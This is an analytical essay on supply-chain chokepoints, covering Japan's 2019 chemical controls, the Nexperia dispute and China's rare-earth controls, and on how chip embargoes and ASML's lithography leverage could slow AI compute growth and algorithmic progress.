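In all three cases below, a government was bargaining. The cases are good evidence of how quickly substitutes and retaliation appear, but weaker evidence of what would happen if someone kept a chokepoint closed for years.

### Japan's chip chemicals, 2019

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour for it during the Second World War. Japan's government said a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 4 July 2019 it began to require individual licences, which could take up to 90 days to review, for shipments of three chemicals to South Korea: photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography), hydrogen fluoride (used for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide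 (used in displays). Officials cited national security. Japan supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and a little under half of its imports of hydrogen fluoride.

Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running despite Japan's restrictions, even though South Korea had seemed certain to lose more than Japan. Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports, while the chemicals earned Japan very little. The two companies used up stocks, bought photoresist from a plant in Belgium and switched to South Korean producers for much of their hydrogen fluoride. South Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to under $10 million in 2020. South Korea also complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an agreement to share military intelligence. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese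 goods, and by September 2019 the number of South Koreans visiting Japan had dropped by more than half.

Japan lifted the controls on the three chemicals in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the victims through a South Korean foundation. The proposal was close to what Japan had wanted, but the controls probably deserve little credit for it, because it came 44 months after they began and the president had his own reasons to repair relations.

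Japan's control over hydrogen fluoride did not meet the condition on substitutes. The photoresist case is less informative. Japan's trade ministry began approving licences in August 2019, before the chipmakers ran out, so nobody found out how long they could have managed without Japanese photoresist.

### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. It makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into cars in large numbers. In 2025 it produced most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, but sent about 70% of its European-made chips to China for packaging.

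On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, would move technology and production out of Europe. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang. On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting their finished parts.

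Several other companies make chips similar to Nexperia's, so a concentration index would not have identified it as a danger. But carmakers have to test and approve each replacement part, which can take months, and many had only weeks of stock. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico on 28 October and later estimated that the shortage reduced that year's operating profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion). As with Akimitsu's metals, the damage was unrelated to the price of the part.

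China began to exempt exports for civilian use in early November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. China got that concession after 46 days, but the court's suspension of Zhang stayed in force. Nexperia's head office had also stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant in late October, so each half of the company was short of something the other half made.

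The Dutch minister was legally free to act and acted quickly, but he could not withstand the response. China met all five conditions, at least for a few weeks. Its position would have weakened if the ban had lasted long enough for carmakers to approve other suppliers' chips.

### China's rare earths, 2025–26

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in motors and missiles. China mines 69% of the world's supply and processes 90%, according to Akimitsu. In early April 2025, days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring case-by-case licences to export seven of the metals. In May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it had too few magnets.

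The United States retaliated with its own chokepoint, chip design tools. In late May it told the leading suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence, and it lifted the restriction in early July after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Design tools score only 2,030 on the concentration index, less than half as much as memory, but American law applied to all the leading suppliers, and they could stop sales within days.

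China announced much wider controls on 9 October 2025. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, foreign-made products that contain Chinese material. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this method to the long reach of American semiconductor controls. China would also have reviewed individually any application to use the materials for the most advanced chips, or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At Busan three weeks later, China paused the October measures for a year. The United States reduced its tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

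China's was the most successful of the three uses of a chokepoint, and it relied largely on rules that had not yet taken effect. China used its leverage to get restrictions on technology loosened, which would, if anything, speed AI up.

The truce has since become shorter and less certain. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The licences for the original seven elements remain in force, according to Global Rift. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate suspension of curbs on critical mineral exports to the United States runs to 27 January 2027.

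Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without agreeing on an extension. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) quotes the United States trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying that much depends on receiving rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". Greer said the governments had planned two six-month extensions but settled on two months because of concerns about compliance. Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reported that American companies had been complaining about insufficient deliveries under the Busan agreement, and that the presidents expected to meet in Miami in mid-December.

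China still meets most of the test's conditions. Its customers lose far more than it does, the effect arrives within weeks, and one government makes the decision. It has withstood American retaliation so far, though it has faced higher tariffs. But its leverage has not given it a veto over American policy. Greer said new American semiconductor controls, which cover 20 to 25 countries, closed loopholes and were already taking effect. Chinese buyers could still apply for licences.

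Of the conditions for leverage, a lack of substitutes is the one China is most likely to lose eventually. Akimitsu finds that rare-earth deposits are less geographically concentrated than refining, so other countries could build processing plants if someone paid for them. In July 2025 the American defence department took a stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Private investors are harder to convince while Chinese supplies keep coming. The Northern Miner's *China truce could stall Canada’s rare earths* (2026) warns that a longer truce could make Canadian projects harder to finance. China can therefore prolong its customers' dependence by restricting supply and then resuming it. A supplier that wanted to slow AI for years would have to restrict supply throughout, which would give investors in a replacement customers they could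 count on.

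## How much a cut in computing power would slow AI

How long a cutoff would delay AI depends on what the company withholds. Cloud providers control chips that are already running. Foundries and memory makers control how many new chips arrive. ASML controls how fast chipmakers can add production capacity, which affects how quickly chip output can grow. A government with authority over any of these companies can restrict the same supply.

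### Stock, flow and growth

The stock, $S$, is the computing power of all the AI chips in the world. The flow, $f$, is the computing power that new chips add each year, and $g$ is the rate at which the flow itself grows. A fraction $d$ of the stock fails or goes out of service each year:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = f - dS, \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = g f$$

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times the total of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They therefore sold about 13 million of these in 2025. The computing power sold each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The table below projects these figures forward, ignoring chip failures and delays, and compares five cuts made at the start of 2026.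 Stocks are in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Cut | Who could make it | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53 | 137 | 345 |
| 30% of existing chips switched off | Cloud providers | 47 | 131 | 339 |
| Half of new chips withheld | Foundry, memory makers | 37 | 78 | 183 |
| Flow stops growing | Lithography maker | 33 | 47 | 60 |
| Half of new chips withheld, and flow stops growing | Both | 27 | 33 | 40 |
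| All new chips withheld | Foundry, memory makers | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Switching off 30% of existing computing power would have the fastest effect, but also the shortest. Chipmakers sold roughly 4 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate the industry would replace the lost computing power in about four and a half months. Withholding half of new chips would have a larger effect. If production kept growing at the same rate from the lower level, it would stay one doubling, or about nine months, behind. Stopping growth in the supply of new chips would have a similar effect in the first year, but by the end of 2028 it would leave the world with about a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

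That row overstates what ASML could do alone. The supply of new AI computing power can grow because chipmakers process more wafers, because AI chips take a larger share of those wafers, or because each chip does more. New lithography machines mostly affect the number of wafers. The largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, so AI chips could displace many phone and computer chips. Better designs also add computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The third-quarter shipments equalled a tenth of all the AI computing power the world had bought by the end of 2025.

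The delay before a cut takes effect also varies. A cloud provider can switch off a data centre almost at once. Cuts to chip supply take longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips usually take about six weeks to six months to go from sale to use. If a foundry stopped making logic dies, it would still have about 16 weeks of unfinished chips to ship, so data centres would run short of new chips after roughly five to ten months. If the memory makers stopped deliveries, packaging would halt, but chips already packaged would keep shipping for about eight weeks. The shortage would then reach data centres after three to eight months, or later if TSMC held spare memory. A lithography embargo takes longest, because existing machines keep printing and an undelivered machine reduces output only from the day it would have started production.

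### How far the leaders could grow on existing chips

If the supply of new chips stops, the leading developers can still increase their computing power by taking over chips that others use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) used 20–30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory used perhaps another 15%. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), advertising and recommendation systems, and fields such as biology and robotics.

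Suppose the leaders hold a share $s$ of the stock and all new supply stops. Their computing power can then grow at most $1/s$ times. If they keep growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, they reach that limit after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln 4} \text{ years}$$

| Leaders' share when supply stops | Most they can grow | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 times | 14 months |
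| 30% | 3.3 times | 10 months |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 6 months |

A reasonable middle case is that the five leading developers have 30% of all AI chips. Adding xAI to Epoch AI's later estimates for the other four gives about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, which is 31% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025 and 38% of those probably running. A complete halt in chip production would therefore affect the leading developers within a year.

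Chips that companies have bought but not yet installed would extend that time. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025. If the leaders held 30% of those, installing the other 4 million would let them grow to 4.2 times their starting computing power instead of 3.3 times, which would take about 12 months instead of 10.

Chip failures have the opposite effect, which is small at first but grows the longer an embargo lasts. If 10% of chips failed each year, an illustrative rate, the leaders would reach their limit about three weeks sooner, with 3.1 times their original computing power. After that, their computing power would shrink because they couldn't buy replacements. Five years after the halt, the world would have 59% of the computing power it started with.

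In practice the leaders could not take over every chip, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and also need chips for their recommendation systems. But developers with enough money are already taking over some of their rivals' hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of that year.

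A later embargo would slow the leaders sooner after it began, though they would have more chips by then. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 30% share of the world's total becomes 40% a year later. An embargo at that point would leave them only eight months of growth at the old rate before they held all the existing computing power.

Developers can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so closing ChatGPT and its other services would have doubled its research compute, equal to six months of growth. It would also have lost the revenue that pays for the chips. Developers can also move chips from research to other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which a limit reduces the share of a developer's compute used for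 research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%, with 51% serving customers. Regulators would need a way to check what the chips are doing, but this 3.3-fold cut in research compute could happen without changing the supply of chips.

### From fewer chips to slower progress

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the software tasks they can complete. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

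Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this trend to compute. They start with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon and $C$ is the training compute. $A$ measures how good the algorithms are, so if $A$ doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the training compute. $E$ is the compute for experiments, which researchers need to find better algorithms. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out, and $\lambda$ measures how much running more experiments helps.

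The first equation means that the time horizon grows at the combined growth rate of $C$ and $A$, multiplied by a number $\varepsilon$ that measures how strongly it responds. The second determines how fast $A$ can grow. For algorithms to keep improving at a steady rate, $A^\beta$ has to grow exactly as fast as $E^\lambda$, so $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. If training and experiments both keep a constant share of total research compute, $R$, the two results combine into

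$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\ln R}{dt}$$

Compute improves AI in two ways, by allowing larger training runs and by powering the experiments that produce better algorithms. Because the time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\varepsilon$ was constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

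The causal claim rests on the equations, because two quantities can rise together for six years without one causing the other. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of that claim using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes built with nearly the same algorithms, so compute varies while $A$ stays roughly fixed. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single value of $\varepsilon$ accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95% after a correction for models trained on more data than their size warranted. They estimated $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

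This evidence is limited because it comes from two families of models, and most of their time horizons were converted from scores on other benchmarks. The largest models also gained somewhat less than the straight line predicts. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. The test also can't show whether experiments need compute, because the algorithms barely varied.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the old trend would predict. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown. Returns to compute may also be diminishing, and there are hints of this in the largest models. If so, models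 would reach a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI's projected slowdown is mild compared with an embargo, because its compute keeps growing throughout. If experimental compute stopped growing, the second equation implies that $A^\beta$ would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor, so algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If $\beta$ is 1 and algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year, they would take two years after the halt to improve as much as they used to in one, and four years to improve sixfold.

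Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model assumes algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, and that extra researchers make no difference. All these results depend on that assumption, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without new chips. When they add human researchers, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But that check assumes a staff that grows 1.6-fold a year, and a developer can add AI researchers much faster than it can hire people.

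### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

Researchers usually measure better algorithms by the compute they save. A new method that matches last year's performance with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain. Epoch AI explains this definition in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. "Better algorithms" here covers almost any improvement except extra compute, including better training data.

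Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold, but their 95% confidence interval is about twofold to 37-fold, so the two estimates are compatible. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Because the two gains multiply, each one's share of the combined gain is calculated from logarithms. Algorithms account for 44% at 3.5-fold a year and 53% at sixfold.

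Algorithms' share may be larger, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress has recently contributed more to capability than compute has. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times that number. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also finds that outside estimates of training compute are typically too high. If so, algorithms must have improved faster than those estimates implied.

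Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without better pretraining, the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most of the difference came from what Anthropic did after pretraining. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so this example doesn't show that capability can rise without more compute.

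A limit of $10^{26}$ operations is low compared with what the leading developers' chips can do. At the H100's rated speed of about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed that many in 12 hours, or in a day and a half at a more realistic third of that speed. Ten thousand H100s would need about six months at the lower speed. An embargo on new chips would therefore not stop any current frontier developer from training another such model, and many smaller organisations could also afford the run if they knew the methods. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more.

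Anthropic still needs the rest of its computing fleet. A developer that can finish a training run in days uses the rest of the year's compute mainly to serve customers and run the experiments that made the training run so efficient. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures weaken the case for limiting the size of training runs much more than the case for limiting total compute.

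### Whether algorithms can improve without more chips

If better algorithms come from experiments, a shortage of chips slows them too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With these exponents, halving research compute slows software progress by 27%, and cutting it by 90% slows progress by 65%. A developer could make up for the halving with 1.8 times as much research labour. Compute matters less here than in the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, where extra labour cannot make up for any of the loss.

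Tadepalli responds to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. He argues that AI tools gave Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute, because researchers with more ideas need more experiments to test them. Counting the extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. He concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective than METR's figure implies.

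Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A design called mixture of experts, in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, might save 10% of the compute in a small run but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms would then come from having more chips. This could explain a low estimate from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years and better model designs 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains amount to less than a doubling each year. But the experiments stopped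 at $10^{19}$ operations and left out everything that happens after pretraining, so scale is only one possible reason the estimate is low.

Davidson accepts that such algorithms make runaway self-improvement less likely but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to their current scale, so their estimates should include little of the benefit from years of growth in compute.

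Whether self-improvement could continue on a fixed number of chips depends on how much research labour better algorithms create. Suppose AI does the research, and its useful labour grows as $A^m$. If $m$ is 1, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do on the same chips. If the new systems are also better researchers, $m$ is higher. Adding this to the version of the model that Whitfill and colleagues use for human staff, with labour's share written as $\alpha$, gives

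$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\,m\alpha\lambda - \beta}$$

Without new chips, progress speeds up if $m\alpha\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Whitfill and colleagues take $\alpha$ as 0.67 and $\lambda/\beta$ as 0.95 for OpenAI, so progress would speed up only if $m$ were above about 1.6. A cut in compute would eventually bring progress close to a standstill if $m$ were 1, but might only delay an acceleration if $m$ were 2.

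AI companies hold the best evidence about that number. METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the published part as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. This is a reason to include some AI labour in the model, but it does not show that the acceleration would survive a chip embargo, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the same time. Anthropic itself says the trend could lead to AI that designs its own successor "given enough compute".

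### Use may slow before research

During a shortage of computing power, AI models can keep getting more capable while fewer people get to use them. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. In 2026 the number of tokens the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If supply and demand started out equal, after a year at those rates capacity would meet 30–40% of demand. With no new chips and no gains in efficiency, it would meet 10%.

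Those efficiency gains could be large. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Some of the difference came from chips better suited to inference. An embargo would end that source of gains, but software would still improve. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of the fall reflects smaller models matching larger ones, and those smaller models can run on old chips. A hospital that wanted only today's quality might therefore pay less for it during an embargo, even while the newest models became scarce and expensive.

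The customers who can pay least would lose access first. A frontier developer can outbid a university or a small company for the same rented chips, and it can raise its own prices before it cuts back on experiments. It cannot keep computing power from its customers indefinitely, because their payments help finance its research. But for the first ten months or so, an embargo would probably limit everyone else's use of AI more than the leading laboratories' research.

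That order matters for the diffuse failure stories because they depend most heavily on adoption. An employer replaces a worker with an AI system when the system does work of the same quality for less money. If computing power becomes more expensive, people stay competitive for longer, starting with low-paid work that would take an AI system a lot of computation. A programmer's employer can pay much more for an hour of AI work, so software companies would probably keep automating through a shortage that stopped many other businesses from doing so.

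## Lithography machines: ASML, its suppliers and the governments above it

If ASML refused to sell EUV machines, chipmakers could keep making chips with the ones they already own. How long those would be enough depends on how many are needed to make AI chips and how well the machines run without ASML's help.

### How an EUV machine makes and directs its light

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer from a stencil called a mask. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

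To make EUV light, the machine drops beads of molten tin into a vacuum, about 50,000 every second. A powerful laser hits each bead once to spread it out and again to heat it to about 220,000°C, as Dylan describes. The tin then gives off EUV light, and a curved mirror collects it. (Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, counts three laser hits, with two to shape the bead. He founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and is not the Dylan who wrote *Challenges to Chokepoints*.)

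Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors would absorb it too, so these are made of many alternating layers, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce one another if each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, or roughly 7 nanometres. A small error in thickness or curvature ruins the effect.

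The light bounces off the mask, then off more mirrors that shrink the pattern, and lands on the wafer. The mask and the wafer move quickly in opposite directions while the machine scans a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres, then stop and move to the next rectangle. Patel says they accelerate at about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Each new layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, so most of the moving parts must be accurate to less than 1 nanometre.

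ASML designs and assembles the machine but depends on three specialists for the light. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source, which has over 450,000 components. Trumpf, in Germany, makes the laser. Zeiss, also German, is the only maker of the mirrors. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine, so ASML needs only about 1,200 a year, too few for anyone to learn the craft through mass production. Some of the knowledge is unwritten, such as how to replace the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which engineers learn by experience. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, and Patel puts the number above 10,000 when counting the suppliers' own suppliers.

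A rival would therefore have to reproduce the work of several companies. For the same reason, ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf, the German government and the American government could each stop production.

### Machines per gigawatt

In March 2026 Patel estimated how many EUV machines it takes to supply a gigawatt of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin chips. The chips require about 55,000 wafers made with a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 with an older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million EUV exposures. The other wafers average about five each, which brings the total to roughly 2 million.

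Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time. The number of machines needed to make one gigawatt of chips a year is then

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760} \approx 3.4$$

He rounds this to three and a half machines. At $300–400 million each, they cost about $1.2 billion, compared with around $50 billion for the data centre. The machines can also make another gigawatt of chips the following year.

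The speed is the least certain number in the calculation. ASML said its newest standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* from January 2026. At 220 an hour, a gigawatt would need little more than one machine. Rated speeds assume favourable conditions, and many chipmakers use older models, so the real requirement is probably between that and Patel's figure. If so, existing machines can supply more AI than his figure implies.

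Patel's count of machines is better supported. He puts the installed fleet at 250–300, with about 70 more arriving in 2026 and 80 in 2027. ASML (2026) gives its capacity for 2026 as around 65 standard machines, not counting a few of a newer type that prints finer detail. It plans 30% more for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 a year, whereas Patel expected just over 100 by 2030. In October, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML said that these plans would not meet demand and that it was looking for ways to exceed them.

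The next table compares how many machines chipmakers would have if ASML delivered its planned output with how many they would have if it stopped selling at the end of 2026. It starts from the middle of Patel's range and assumes that no machine retires.

| End of year | Machines with sales | AI chips they could make a year | Machines without sales | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 97 gigawatts | 340 | none |
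| 2027 | 425 | 121 gigawatts | 340 | 20% |
| 2028 | 535 | 153 gigawatts | 340 | 36% |

A refusal would freeze the industry's capacity at 97 gigawatts a year, far more than AI uses. Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, making the chips for them would occupy 70 machines, or about a quarter of the fleet he counted. The rest print chips for phones, personal computers and other products.

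AI companies could therefore buy roughly four times as many chips without one new lithography machine, provided they outbid everyone else. If their demand for wafers grew 2.5-fold each year, they would use up that slack in about 18 months. Better chip designs would make it last longer. Patel thinks AI can take hardly any more capacity from phones and computers, but this is hard to reconcile with his own figures or with Epoch AI's low estimate of AI's share of advanced logic capacity. He also expects lithography to become the main constraint on AI only in 2028 or 2029. A refusal in 2027 would bring that date forward, but in the first year only people buying phones would notice much difference.

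ASML would also have to stop selling upgrades that make installed machines faster. Otherwise, those machines would produce more wafers every year even if ASML sold no new ones. Patel expects the power of the light source to double from 500 to 1,000 watts.

### Withdrawing parts and service

ASML could withdraw its engineers who work inside customers' plants. This would be a much stronger step than refusing new sales, because it would reduce the output of machines already in use.

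Patel's figure of 90% uptime is for machines that ASML maintains. ASML has not published how quickly they would deteriorate without its parts and staff. Chipmakers employ skilled engineers and keep spares, and they could strip some machines to repair others. But if uptime fell by half, the 340 machines would do the work of 170, a loss equal to more than two and a half years of deliveries at the 2026 rate. Factory output would fall within weeks of the breakdowns, although data centres would still have several months of unfinished chips on the way.

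Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to ASML (2026), and about €8.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If ASML withheld them, it would give up revenue and break contracts with customers that can sue.

ASML may have a faster method, which is to disable its machines remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. TSMC would presumably want its machines switched off in an invasion, so the report is not evidence that ASML could disable them against TSMC's wishes. A customer that feared a remote shutdown could also disconnect its machines from outside networks.

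Disconnecting the machines would cause its own problems. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not run the company's plants because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He had a reason to stress that dependence, because he was trying to discourage an invasion. But the dependence also gives ASML its strongest means of cutting chip production without a hidden switch.

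### The United States, the Netherlands and sales to China

Governments have disputed who decides where ASML's machines go. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. From 2022 to 2024 it negotiated with the United States over immersion DUV machines, an older type that prints through a film of water and can make chips down to about 7 nanometres. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments to find out whether ASML gave the Dutch any leverage.

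The rules classified the machines by overlay, which is how accurately they align each layer of a chip with the one before. The June 2023 controls covered machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better, and the later controls extended this to 2.4 nanometres.

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal to limit immersion DUV sales |
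| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's three most advanced immersion models |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licenses shipments to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims control over two older models if a buyer would use them for advanced chips |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes licences for two of the advanced models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for the two older models |
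| December 2024 | United States | Extends its controls to ASML machines re-exported from other countries |

American export rules usually cover a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 the United States lowered that share to zero for the two older models, so any American part brought them under the rules. When the Netherlands adopted matching controls a year later, the American claim to control their export lapsed.

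ASML used the delay to ship DUV machines to China, sending 21 in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023, and its share of ASML's total sales doubled to 29%. American officials were angry, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained in person to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. One American official said Wennink blamed the Dutch government. The Dutch government had not realised how many machines ASML was selling to China, and Dylan cites reports that Prime Minister Mark Rutte reprimanded Wennink.

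The Dutch arguably had leverage. They won months of extra sales after agreeing to the deal. The United States also restricted its own companies first, and Lam Research suffered most. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, called these restrictions a "down payment" in response to allies who wanted the United States to share the cost. The Dutch had long complained that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese chipmakers cope without EUV. Even the American claim over the older models may have suited the Dutch, since they could tell China they had no choice.

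Dylan finds the opposite case stronger. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to hurt Chinese chip production, and it had agreed the timetable with the Dutch in advance. The Dutch revoked the licences soon after the Americans discovered the shipments. Throughout the talks, the United States could have applied its foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table". The rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

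The officials gave two main reasons for not using the rule sooner, and no one cited Dutch retaliation. Some feared that allies would design American components out of their products. More cited President Biden's commitment to alliances, and several now thought they should have pushed harder.

This is good evidence that ASML's position did not frighten the United States. But the Dutch were trying to keep selling machines to China and had never threatened to withhold them from Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, so such a threat could hardly have delayed anyone. Former officials may also be reluctant to say that a small ally deterred them.

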